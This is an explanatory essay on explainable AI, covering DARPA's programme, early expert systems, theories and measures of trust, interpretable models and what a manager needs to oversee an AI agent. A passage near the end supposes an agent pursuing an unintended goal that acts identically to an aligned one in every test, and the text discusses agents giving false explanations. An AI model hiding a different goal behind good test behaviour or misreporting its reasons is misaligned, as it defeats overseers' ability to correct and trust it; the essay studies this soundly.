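# Explainable AI and the need to trust and manage AI agents

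## What explainable AI was meant to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make AI systems give reasons for their decisions that people can understand. Work on the problem goes back to the 1970s, when medical advice programs first included commands for asking why. Much of the field's present agenda comes from a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in 2016. DARPA argued that people who depend on AI systems need to know when to trust them and how to manage them, and that explanations would help with both.

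### An operator and a drone

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, David Gunning (2016), the manager of DARPA's programme, presented prospective bidders with one of the agency's intended tasks, in which an operator directs an autonomous drone through a series of missions. The drone is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often many in sequence. It learned its rules of conduct in a simulator rather than from a programmer, using reinforcement learning, a method in which the system tries actions and the training procedure strengthens those that earn a reward. After each flight, the operator reviews what the drone did and decides which further tasks to delegate to it.

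Suppose the drone broke off its last survey halfway and flew home. The flight log gives its position and speed at every moment, but the decision to turn back came from a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights adjusted during training. Such a model is opaque, meaning that a person can read every number in it and still not know why it did what it did. The drone may have responded to a headwind, a fault in its camera, or some quirk of the simulator. The cause matters because tomorrow's mission is over different terrain. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), notes that conditions in the field often differ from the design specifications and that operators will want to use such systems on missions nobody anticipated.

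An explanation is information given to a person about why a system decided or acted as it did. The operator could use two kinds. What researchers call a local explanation covers a single decision (the headwind would have used up the battery reserve) and helps the operator judge yesterday's flight. To decide about tomorrow's flight, the operator needs a global explanation, which covers the whole system's strengths and weaknesses and what it will probably do in conditions it has not met. Collecting local explanations does not produce a global one, since a hundred accurate accounts of flights in calm weather may reveal nothing about how the system handles ice on the wings.

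The operator here is the user, the person who depends on the agent's decisions and receives the explanation. Sending the drone out is reliance, which is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. An operator may rely on a drone they don't trust if they have no other aircraft.

### From printed rules to opaque models

Early AI programs reasoned with rules that people had written, so they could print the steps of their reasoning. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recount in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that MYCIN's first explanation command, RULE, began as a debugging aid that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then added an English translation. In later versions, a physician could type WHY repeatedly to move from the question on the screen up to the goal at the top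 of the chain of reasoning, or HOW to go down its other branches.

Users still found this inadequate. One MYCIN rule held that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) points out that the program could show the rule but contained nothing about how living in the valley leads to the infection. It therefore could not explain to a physician why the rule was right.

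Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, described the same gap in a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in too large a dose. For a patient with a thyroid disorder, the program printed that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and had moved the disorder from one internal list to another. Most of these steps were record-keeping, more likely to confuse a physician than to help. The printout only hinted at the important fact, that the program was about to lower the dose, and it could not give the medical reason. The programmer had needed that reason to write the program, but the program could run without it. Swartout's remedy was to have a computer write the advice program from stated medical principles and record why each step was there.

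By the end of the 1980s, researchers largely agreed that showing users a trace of a program's reasoning did not adequately explain it. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) judged that edited traces helped with debugging but were of limited value to most users. Johanna Moore and Swartout called the belief that such a trace is an explanation the "recap as explanation" myth.

Buchanan and Shortliffe report that in a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable program. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of fifteen desirable abilities in which never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. But poor explanations were probably not the only reason these programs failed to enter hospitals. MYCIN also had practical problems, since someone had to type in all the patient data by hand, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took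 twenty minutes.

Interest in explanation faded along with rule-based programs from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. MYCIN could recap its chain of inference, which was a poor explanation, but a deep neural network has no readable chain to recap. The new machine-learning systems worked far better than the old programs, and DARPA presented the loss of explainability as partly a result of that success. Mueller and colleagues, whose review DARPA funded, expected that the new systems might struggle to produce even the kind of explanation researchers had found inadequate in the early 1980s.

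### DARPA's programme

DARPA began planning its explainable AI programme in 2015 and issued its call for proposals in August 2016. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to William Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. Clancey had worked on MYCIN and later joined the programme's psychology team. The programme aimed to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. Appropriate trust is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not, so an explanation that persuades an operator not to fly a drone in a storm is a successful one.

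According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency defines an explainable AI system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. Only the first ability concerns single decisions. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand the systems through effective explanations and meant to draw on the psychology of explanation.

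Gunning stated the aim more concretely, as six questions that users of current systems could not get answered. The right-hand column applies them to the drone.

| The user's question | What the drone operator wants to know |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | What made the drone break off the survey? |
| Why not something else? | Why did it fly home when it could have landed and waited? |
| When do you succeed? | In what weather and over what terrain does it finish its missions? |
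| When do you fail? | Where does it tend to lose its way or miss its target? |
| When can I trust you? | Is tomorrow's mission one it can handle? |
| How do I correct an error? | What would stop it from turning back needlessly again? |

DARPA was least confident about the last of these, correcting errors. The slides list it as "extra credit", and DARPA conceded in the call that it would be beyond most machine learning of the time. Because correcting errors is a large part of managing an agent, the programme promised more on trust than on management from the start.

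DARPA assumed that the most accurate models, such as deep networks, tended to be the hardest to explain, and that the easiest to explain, such as decision trees, tended to be less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call "notional", which plots no measurements. The call sketched three strategies to give developers a range of options.

- **Deep explanation** modifies a deep network so that it learns features people can put a name to, or trains a second network to produce explanations, in the way that other networks produce captions for pictures.
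- **Interpretable models** are models that a person can follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Here the explanation is the model.
- **Model induction** leaves the original model alone and treats it as a black box. The method varies the inputs, observes the outputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately like the original. The result is a post-hoc explanation, one that a separate method or model produces after the decision.

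Eleven teams built systems that had to combine an explainable model with an interface for presenting the explanations. A twelfth team worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. The teams chose between two problem areas. In the first, data analysis, an algorithm sifts images, video and other records and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which to pursue and which are false alarms. In the second, autonomy, an agent such as the drone makes a series of decisions, and the user judges it afterwards. For autonomy, DARPA wanted explanations of the higher-level decisions that affect a mission and had little interest in the fine control of motors.

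An explanation counted as effective only if it helped somebody, and Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people, not automatic scores, could establish this. The plan was to have users do the same task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. The evaluators would measure the users' satisfaction, their performance, the appropriateness of their trust, and their mental model, which is a person's own picture of how a system works and what it will do next. DARPA had also intended to test all the teams on common problems. In their 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek report that the programme dropped the common problems to cover a wider range of domains, which made it hard to compare one team's results with another's.

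Researchers outside the programme gave similar reasons for wanting explanations. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) name three needs. The first is trust. Doctors who use a neural network to diagnose cancer, for example, must be confident that the diagnosis has a clear rationale. The second is interaction, because people who work in a team with an AI system need to know why it suggests something they would not have done. The third is transparency, because when a system makes a decision that is wrong or disputed, somebody has to establish why, perhaps for legal reasons. They also repeat the lesson of the 1980s that people who ask for an explanation generally do not want an algorithm's steps put into plain language. Nor do they generally want to be told that an action brought the system closer to its goal.

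These aims differ from those of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of internal mechanisms by intervening on them, to evaluate, predict and control a model's behaviour. A researcher's map of a network's circuits can be correct without helping the drone operator predict what the system will do tomorrow. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) accordingly limits its criticism to methods that claim to be useful to stakeholders and exempts research on model internals that seeks scientific understanding.

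### The argument in five premises

Set out step by step, the case for explainable AI runs as follows.

1. People rely on an agent well only if their trust follows its reliability.
2. Trust follows reliability only if people understand why the agent decides as it does.
3. Approving, correcting or stopping an agent needs the same understanding.
4. Explanations give people that understanding.
5. Agents can give explanations that are true.

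Understanding is necessary if premises 1 to 3 hold, and explanations can supply it if premises 4 and 5 hold. Any one of the premises can be false while the others are true. If premise 2 is false, an operator might learn when to trust the drone from its record alone, and explanations would be helpful but not necessary. If premise 4 is false, users still need understanding, but explanations do not provide it. If premise 5 is false, the result would be worse, because explanations would give users a false understanding.

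Premises 1 and 2 are claims about people, so testing them requires psychology. Inspecting the drone cannot show whether an operator's trust rises and falls with the drone's reliability. Early writers did not always distinguish trust from appropriate trust. Buchanan and Shortliffe were arguing for more trust when they reasoned that users who see how a system reaches its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust it on new ones. Swartout came closer to DARPA's later aim by suggesting that an explanation can help a user notice when a system is working outside its expertise.

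Premise 3 also has an early source. Buchanan and Shortliffe credit a 1973 essay by G. Anthony Gorry of MIT, who wanted a medical program to show the facts and steps in its deductions so that an expert could correct them. They add that physicians must understand the basis for a program's advice because they are morally and legally responsible for acting on it. Correcting a decision involves logic as well as psychology, because the user must work out how the conclusion depends on its grounds and find the fact or step that would have changed the result had it been different.

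Under premise 4, psychology needs help from language processing, the branch of AI that deals with understanding and producing text. An explanation has to reach a particular person in words or pictures, and what it should include depends on what that person already knows. MYCIN's developers found that a simple question from a user could mean four or five different things, depending on the user's knowledge, the patient's data and the earlier conversation. A good explanation also leaves things out because, as Mueller and colleagues note, explaining what somebody already understands can make them suspect they have missed something.

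Experiments can also test Premise 4, but machine-learning researchers have seldom run them. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 11% included a user study. Such studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which the count excluded.

Premise 5 is first a question of logic, because it requires a standard for when an explanation is correct. That standard is faithfulness, which means that the explanation accurately describes what produced the decision rather than merely sounding plausible. Older programs had an advantage when they built explanations from their own code, because those explanations could not contradict the code. Swartout saw the danger of explanations that a programmer had written in advance, since anyone could change the code without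 updating the text.

Learned models reopen that gap. Model induction explains a model's decision with a second model that only approximates the first. DARPA went further in its call, suggesting that story generation might "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Language processing makes such explanations easy to read but no more accurate. An operator who is told that the drone turned back because of the wind, when its camera had failed, may well send it out again on the next calm day.

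## Trust, and whether it needs explanation

The case for explainable AI rests partly on the claim that a person's trust in an agent can track its reliability only if the person understands why the agent makes its decisions. Papagni (2022), in *Explainable artificial agents*, makes a weaker claim, that well-adjusted trust depends on several things, including the agent's performance, its accuracy and how understandable it is. Whether either claim is true depends on what trust means. If it means confidence in a system's reasoning, then trust requires understanding by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

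### Relying on a system without trusting it

Suppose the drone operator has only one aircraft, does not trust it, and has to survey a flooded valley today. The operator launches the drone and watches the video feed with a hand on the recall button. A useful definition of trust should distinguish this operator from a colleague who launches the same drone and leaves it unmonitored.

Most accounts of trust in machines borrow from research on trust between people. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the person trusting them, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose, and trust is the willingness to take that risk, which is separate from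 actually taking it. Mayer and colleagues point out that people often cooperate with someone they do not trust, perhaps because a powerful manager would punish a betrayal, or because they have no alternative. The reluctant operator has no alternative and is unwillingly exposed to the drone's mistakes, so by this definition they do not trust it.

Trust is also different from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the boss's reaction, but they won't trust the boss enough to bring bad news. Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good) and integrity (holding to principles that the trusting person accepts). Ability is specific to a domain, so a colleague who is excellent at technical analysis may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. The definition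 covers parties that people perceive as acting of their own will, so it fits a drone poorly. An operator can judge a drone's ability, but can at best call it benevolent only in a figurative sense.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the concept of trust to machines. They define it as the attitude that an agent, either a person or an automated system, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Following an established model in social psychology, they argue that beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, so a pilot may trust an autopilot but not have time to engage it, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload is too heavy. Counting how often people use a system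 is therefore an unreliable way to measure their trust in it.

Lee and See name performance, process and purpose as the grounds for trusting a machine, in place of ability, integrity and benevolence. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended its present use. A track record gives evidence of performance, while explanations mostly give evidence of process.

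Lee and See also say that appropriate trust is calibrated, meaning its level matches what the system can do. It should have good resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust. An operator who feels equally confident in a drone that completes half its missions and one that completes nearly all of them has poor resolution. Trust should also be specific, because an operator may have good reason to trust the drone's navigation but not its camera, or to trust the drone in the morning but not in the afternoon when the wind picks up. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have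 helped them.

Trust can be calibrated by luck, however. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) therefore count trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They define trust in an AI as trust that it will keep to some contract, such as diagnosing accurately or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trustworthiness is thus a property of the system, and a person can trust a system that lacks it or fail to trust one that has it. The test for warranted trust is whether the user's trust would fall if somebody secretly made the model worse. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional would go on trusting it, so that trust is unwarranted even if the tool happens to be good.

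The reluctant operator neither trusts nor distrusts the drone as Jacovi and colleagues define those terms. Trust requires believing that the drone can keep to its contract, and the operator does not believe this. But distrust includes refusing to be vulnerable, and the operator accepted vulnerability by launching the drone.

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) adopts the view that to trust something is to rely on it with little or no checking. It distinguishes simple trust, a readiness to rely without checking and without believing that the system is trustworthy, from paradigmatic trust, in which that belief is the reason for not checking. By this standard, the operator at the recall button does not trust the drone. A harder case is an overworked operator who distrusts the drone but cannot watch it because he has five others to fly. Ferrario and Loi allow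 that a lack of time can produce simple trust, which they consider defective, but they deny that a physician who wants to supervise an AI and is not free to do so trusts it in the full sense. Lee and See's definition handles the overworked operator more easily, because it lets us say that he relies on the drone without monitoring or trusting it. Ferrario and Loi's definition has a practical advantage, since researchers can observe how often somebody checks.

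Definitions that practitioners agree on tend to be looser. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that international experts settled on a minimal one, giving an AI system discretionary power over a particular health care task. This is close to delegation, and by this definition even the reluctant operator who let the drone fly itself trusts it somewhat. The choice of definition matters when someone reports that an explanation "increased trust". The result could mean that users felt more positive about the system, used it more, or checked it less, and none of these shows that they became better at knowing when it is right.

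### Measuring reliance

Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people how much they trust a model is meaningless when they have nothing to lose or already know the right answer. They judged that only two or three of the seven text datasets in ERASER, a collection that researchers use to test explanation methods, involved both real effort for the reader and possible harm from a wrong answer. To find out how much of a person's trust is warranted, they propose measuring it, altering the model (for example, by damaging it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring again. The change in trust shows how much it depends on the model's actual quality.

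Behaviour gives more direct evidence. A researcher who knows which of the AI's answers were right can measure how well a user relied on them in three ways. Agreement with correct output is the share of the AI's right answers that the user accepts. Error recovery is the share of its wrong answers that the user rejects and replaces with the right one. False trust is the share of the answers the user judges correct that are in fact wrong. The definition of false trust comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which reports agreement with correct output under its usual statistical name, recall.

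Suppose three people use an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases. User A accepts every answer. Users B and C each accept 72 of the right answers, but B accepts 6 of the wrong ones and C accepts 18. Each case has many possible answers, and a user who rejects the AI's answer works the case out alone and gets it right half the time, whether or not the AI was right.

| Measure | Formula | User A | User B | User C |
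|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct output | right answers accepted ÷ all right answers | 80/80 = 100% | 72/80 = 90% | 72/80 = 90% |
| Error recovery | wrong answers replaced with the right one ÷ all wrong answers | 0/20 = 0% | 7/20 = 35% | 1/20 = 5% |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 20/100 = 20% | 6/78 = 7.7% | 18/90 = 20% |
| Final accuracy | (right answers accepted + rejected cases that end right) ÷ all cases | (80 + 0)/100 = 80% | (72 + 11)/100 = 83% | (72 + 5)/100 = 77% |

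User B does best. Compared with accepting every answer, B loses four cases by rejecting 8 right answers and gains seven by rejecting 14 wrong ones. User C rejects the same 8 right answers but only 2 wrong ones.

Now suppose that C starts to receive an explanation with every answer, finds the explanations persuasive, and begins to accept every answer, as A does. C's acceptance rate rises from 90% to 100% for both right and wrong answers, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust. But C still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust stays at 20%, because when someone accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of wrong answers among those they accept equals the AI's error rate. Error recovery drops from 5% to zero.

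Final accuracy does rise, from 77% to 80%, and it would be easy to give the explanations credit for this. The gain comes from C being worse at the task than the AI. Let *a* be the rate at which a user accepts answers, right or wrong, *p* the AI's accuracy, and *q* the user's accuracy on the cases they reject. Then:

final accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.5, raising *a* from 0.9 to 1 adds three percentage points to accuracy. It would add nothing if the user were as accurate as the AI, and would subtract one point if the user were right 90% of the time. Telling users to accept every answer would have the same effect as the explanations. To reach B's 83%, an explanation has to change which answers people accept, because a user who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate cannot be more accurate than the better of the two, user or AI.

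False trust can also mislead when considered alone. Someone who accepts one right answer and rejects the other 99 answers has a false trust of zero but a final accuracy of about 50%. False trust depends on the AI's error rate too. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right and four wrong answers, so a participant who accepted everything would have a false trust of 50%, compared with 20% for user A. False trust figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if their AIs were wrong equally often.

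### Trust without understanding

Doctors have trusted many treatments before anyone could explain how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing its mechanism, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood, though how it works is still uncertain. They had good grounds for this trust because they could see what happened to patients who took the drugs.

Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not, and more of them died. Where knowledge of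 causes is as patchy as it is in medicine, a good trial is better evidence that a treatment works than a plausible explanation of why it should.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied similar reasoning to medical AI in 2021. As Ferrario and Loi summarise it, people may justifiably believe an AI's results if a reliable process produces them, and they can establish that reliability without examining the algorithm's inner workings. A physician could gather evidence of it by comparing the AI's diagnoses with their own over many patients. Durán had first developed this position, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. Ferrario and Loi also notice that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, writing in one place that more transparency is not always necessary and in another that transparency is necessary though not sufficient. Only the first claim fits the rest of their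 argument.

Ferrario and Loi go further and argue that explanations are unlikely to contribute directly to a user's justified trust in an AI. Tests can show how often the AI is right, but an explanation of a diagnosis does not. A physician who studies explanations to catch mistakes is monitoring the AI, which on their definition is the opposite of trusting it. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but the physician then has a reason to check less because the test results have improved. They consider it unjustified to treat an explainable model with limited testing as more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

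They do give explanation a role in the trust that patients have in a physician and an AI working together. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The AI is on average more accurate than doctors with this dermatologist's level of experience, so overruling it seems rash. But a heat map shows the dermatologist that the pixels that contributed most to the AI's classification lie well away from the lesion, which is a good reason to ignore the AI in this case. The explanation makes the pair more reliable, though not the AI itself. Patients have more reason to trust the pair because the physician does not trust the AI completely.

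The disagreement with DARPA is smaller than it seems. A dermatologist who uses explanations to decide which classifications to accept is not trusting the AI in Ferrario and Loi's sense, but in Lee and See's terms has highly specific trust, like user B. The example also makes heat maps look a little more useful than they are, because the highlighted pixels were in a place that could not matter. Communications of the ACM's *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* describes a less clear-cut case from a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which the heat map for a diagnosis of pneumonia covered a large part of one section of a lung. A doctor could not tell from it whether the AI had responded to a sign of disease, the outline of the heart, or some quirk of the image. In such cases, doctors tend to assume that the AI responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves.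 So although a highlight in an absurd place is a reason to reject an answer, one in a sensible place is only weak support for accepting it.

Another criticism concerns whether explanations increase people's trust. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collected claims from the research literature that explainability produces, raises or is a precondition for trust, and compared them with psychological studies, several of which had found no effect or a negative one. They suggest that the user's trust may already be as high as it can go, that the explanation may reveal a fault, or that the user may not understand the explanation or know how to judge the system by it. According to a more recent review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, explanations may increase, decrease or not change clinicians' trust, depending on how they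 are presented and how clinicians interpret them.

These findings count against the idea that explanations reliably raise trust, but not against the claim that appropriate trust needs understanding, since an explanation that reveals a fault ought to lower trust. Kästner and colleagues accept this and propose that engineers should aim first for trustworthiness, which they define more broadly than Jacovi and colleagues do. They consider a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. A new cancer detector may therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it.

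In this account, an accurate explanation makes a system more trustworthy by giving someone a justification they lacked. Kästner and colleagues present this as a point about what would justify a belief, so a survey of users' feelings could not settle it. But the argument shows only that explanations can help, since the results of a large, well-run trial would also give the oncologist a justification.

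People also trust things on other people's word. Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, in *Social Explainability of AI*, observe that most passengers board a plane with little idea of how it works and without knowing the pilot, because they trust the authorities that govern aviation. Jacovi and colleagues also count an expert's opinion as a legitimate source of trust for non-experts. This is strong evidence that users don't need to understand a system themselves, but weaker evidence that nobody needs to, since engineers do know why planes fly. Regulators of a deep neural network would have its test results and its developers' account of the training, but no comparable theory of how it reaches its decisions.

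### An oracle with a perfect record

In 2018, Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's chief decision scientist, asked an audience to choose between two spaceships, according to Communications of the ACM. One comes with exact equations for how it works but has never flown. Nobody knows how the other one works, but it has passed extensive tests and flown successfully for years. The tested ship looks like the sensible choice for a journey like those it has already made, but the choice is harder for a different kind of journey.

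A hypothetical oracle is a sealed box that labels any mushroom safe or poisonous and gives no reasons. Foragers have tested it on 10,000 mushrooms picked at random in one country's forests, and a laboratory has confirmed every label. If the oracle's true error rate were *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives an *e* of roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 perfect trials, a forager can be 95% confident that the oracle is wrong less than about 0.03% of the time. The forager does not need an explanation to eat the mushrooms it labels safe, so reliability can justify trust without understanding.

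Now somebody takes the oracle to another continent, where different species grow. The box and its record are the same, but the 0.03% figure applied to mushrooms from the old forests and gives no limit on errors among new species. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point when they describe trust based on observed behaviour as, in essence, trust in the evaluation. A record supports trust only if the test cases resemble the cases in which the user will depend on the system.

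Here an explanation would help a lot. If the oracle detects toxins chemically, and can detect those found in the new species, it will probably be as reliable as it was at home. If it compares the cap and gills with those of species from home, the forager shouldn't rely on it. But even a true explanation helps only a forager who knows something about mushrooms. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people gain trust from a system's reasoning only when they already have some idea of what good reasoning about the problem looks like.

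The alternative is to send new mushrooms to the laboratory until the oracle has a second record. That would work without anyone understanding the oracle, but people would have to hold off eating in the meantime. Understanding is therefore most valuable when people must decide before a relevant record can exist. DARPA's operators would often be in that position, because they were to use their systems on missions nobody had anticipated.

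Rare events cause the same difficulty even when the location stays the same. Suppose a drone has completed 998 of 1,000 missions, and the two it failed were the only two in which ice formed on its wings. It has failed every time it met ice, although its overall record looks dependable. By the calculation used for the oracle, showing with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of icy flights would require about 300 icy flights without a failure. At two icy flights per thousand missions, that would take about 150,000 missions.

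Supporters of testing can fairly reply that engineers don't have to wait for icy weather, because they can fly the drone in artificial ice 300 times. Jacovi and colleagues recommend this sort of test, designed around a particular contract, because a general score can hide a particular weakness. But someone must first think of testing for ice, and an explanation of how the drone estimates its airspeed might lead an engineer to think of it.

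A system can also have an excellent record because it accurately predicts the wrong thing. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. This was correct in the hospital data, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The network had learned to predict who would die given the treatment they received, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without it. Further testing on past patients would only have confirmed the network's accuracy, so to find the problem, someone had to see what it had learned about asthma and know why that was dangerous.

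The hospital could have tested the network in its intended role, by letting it influence admissions and then counting deaths. Such a trial would have exposed the mistake, but it would have risked sending home patients who needed intensive care.

A wrong goal is harder to detect in an agent, which acts as well as predicts. An agent with the goal its user intended would have the same record as an agent with a different goal that happened to call for the same actions in every test. A similar problem arises with people. Mayer and colleagues remark that someone may behave well only because of strong controls, and that others may be unwilling to be vulnerable to that person once the controls are gone. Lee and See cite evidence that trust based on understanding a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based only on the partner's reliability. Testers can try to tell the two agents apart by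 creating situations in which the two goals call for different actions, but they have to guess what the unintended goal might be.

Explanation still depends on testing. A user who relies on an explanation to decide whether the oracle will work abroad needs some reason to think the explanation accurately describes how the oracle works. Usually the reason is that someone has tested explanations of this kind and found them accurate. The user is then relying on the explanations' track record instead of the oracle's, which is an improvement only if the explanations have had relevant tests and the oracle has not.

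### Using models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model, such as a simpler model that approximates it, cannot be entirely faithful. If the simpler model reproduced the opaque one exactly, people could use it instead. If it matches in only 90 of 100 cases, then in the other 10 it explains a decision that the opaque model did not make. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so this mismatch cannot arise.

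Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Research cited in Communications of the ACM shows that they can do as well as opaque ones on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, such as a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. DARPA's graph, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, is therefore a poor guide to many of the decisions that worry people most, including those about loans and parole. For images and language, however, deep networks have performed very well, and a short list of rules is not a realistic substitute. A drone that navigates by camera has to use something like a deep network for at least part of its work.

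Where interpretability does reduce accuracy, the objection to it is moral. If an opaque model gives the correct diagnosis in 92% of cases and an interpretable one in 89%, choosing the interpretable one means 30 more wrong diagnoses per thousand patients. Some critics have therefore called a general preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build it. The reply is partly right, since a model that doctors refuse to use helps no patient. But it depends on clinicians' preferences, which can change when they see results. The pneumonia case gives Rudin better support. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight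 given to asthma. The neural network scored higher at predicting the wrong thing, so its extra accuracy would have done little for patients.

Whether a model is interpretable also depends on who is reading it. Ferrario and Loi doubt that a decision tree with a thousand branching points is any easier to understand than an opaque model. Jacovi and colleagues add that even a small tree gives a layperson no trust on a specialist problem, because they don't know what a sensible tree would contain. Rudin's advice therefore suits a hospital whose doctors can read the model and recognise a bad rule about asthma, but it helps patients less because they would still depend on those doctors.

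*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate an opaque model's reasoning. It argues that they can still improve users' working understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. People can safely use an approximation when they can check it, as drivers check a map against the road, but a doctor may have nothing to compare an inaccurate explanation with. Greater accuracy would be a real benefit of explanations if it came from doctors catching more of the AI's mistakes, as user B does. If it came only from doctors accepting more of whatever the AI recommends, they could have had the same improvement without the explanations.

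## What people need in order to manage an agent

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI has to decide whether to accept it. Someone managing an AI agent has more to decide, because the agent takes many actions in a row and may spend money or delete files. To correct an agent, people need to understand why it decides as it does. For most other management tasks, they mainly need to know what the agent has done and what it will do next, although the argument for explainable AI is based on the assumption that approving and stopping an agent also require understanding its reasons.

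### Six acts of managing

Suppose an office manager uses an agent to book business trips on a company card. An engineer has to be in Lisbon for a client meeting at ten on Tuesday morning, and the budget is €700. The manager can learn about the agent from an explanation (why it acted as it did), a forecast (what it will do) or a log (what it has done).

| Act | What the manager must know | What supplies it |
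|---|---|---|
| Delegating the task | Whether the agent can handle this trip, and what it assumes when instructions are incomplete | A forecast based on its record |
| Setting permissions | The most damage it could do with the card | A forecast of the worst case |
| Approving a step | What the step will do, whether it fits the task, and whether anyone can undo it | A forecast, with an explanation if the step looks odd |
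| Interrupting | What the agent is doing now and what comes next | A live log and a forecast |
| Correcting | What caused the mistake | A true explanation |
| Reviewing afterwards | What the agent did and whether the result is right | A log, checked against outside evidence |

The manager has seen the agent book forty trips without trouble, though all were domestic. She still delegates this trip, but caps spending at €700 and allows payments only to airlines and hotels. The cap limits the damage no matter how the agent reasons, so she can set it without understanding the agent.

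The agent then asks to buy a non-refundable ticket for Monday night, though she had expected a Tuesday flight. A reason helps her decide here, and she approves after learning that the first Tuesday flight lands at 9:40, too late to reach the meeting by ten. The live log then shows the agent comparing hotels 15 kilometres from the client's office. To pause it in time, she needs to see this and know that payment comes next. She can find out why the agent is looking there after she has stopped it.

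However, the right fix depends on why the agent made the mistake. If it took the client's address from an old invoice, she has to supply the right one. If it put price ahead of distance, correcting the address won't help, and she has to tell it how far away a hotel can be. She will fix the wrong thing if the agent's explanation of its choice is false.

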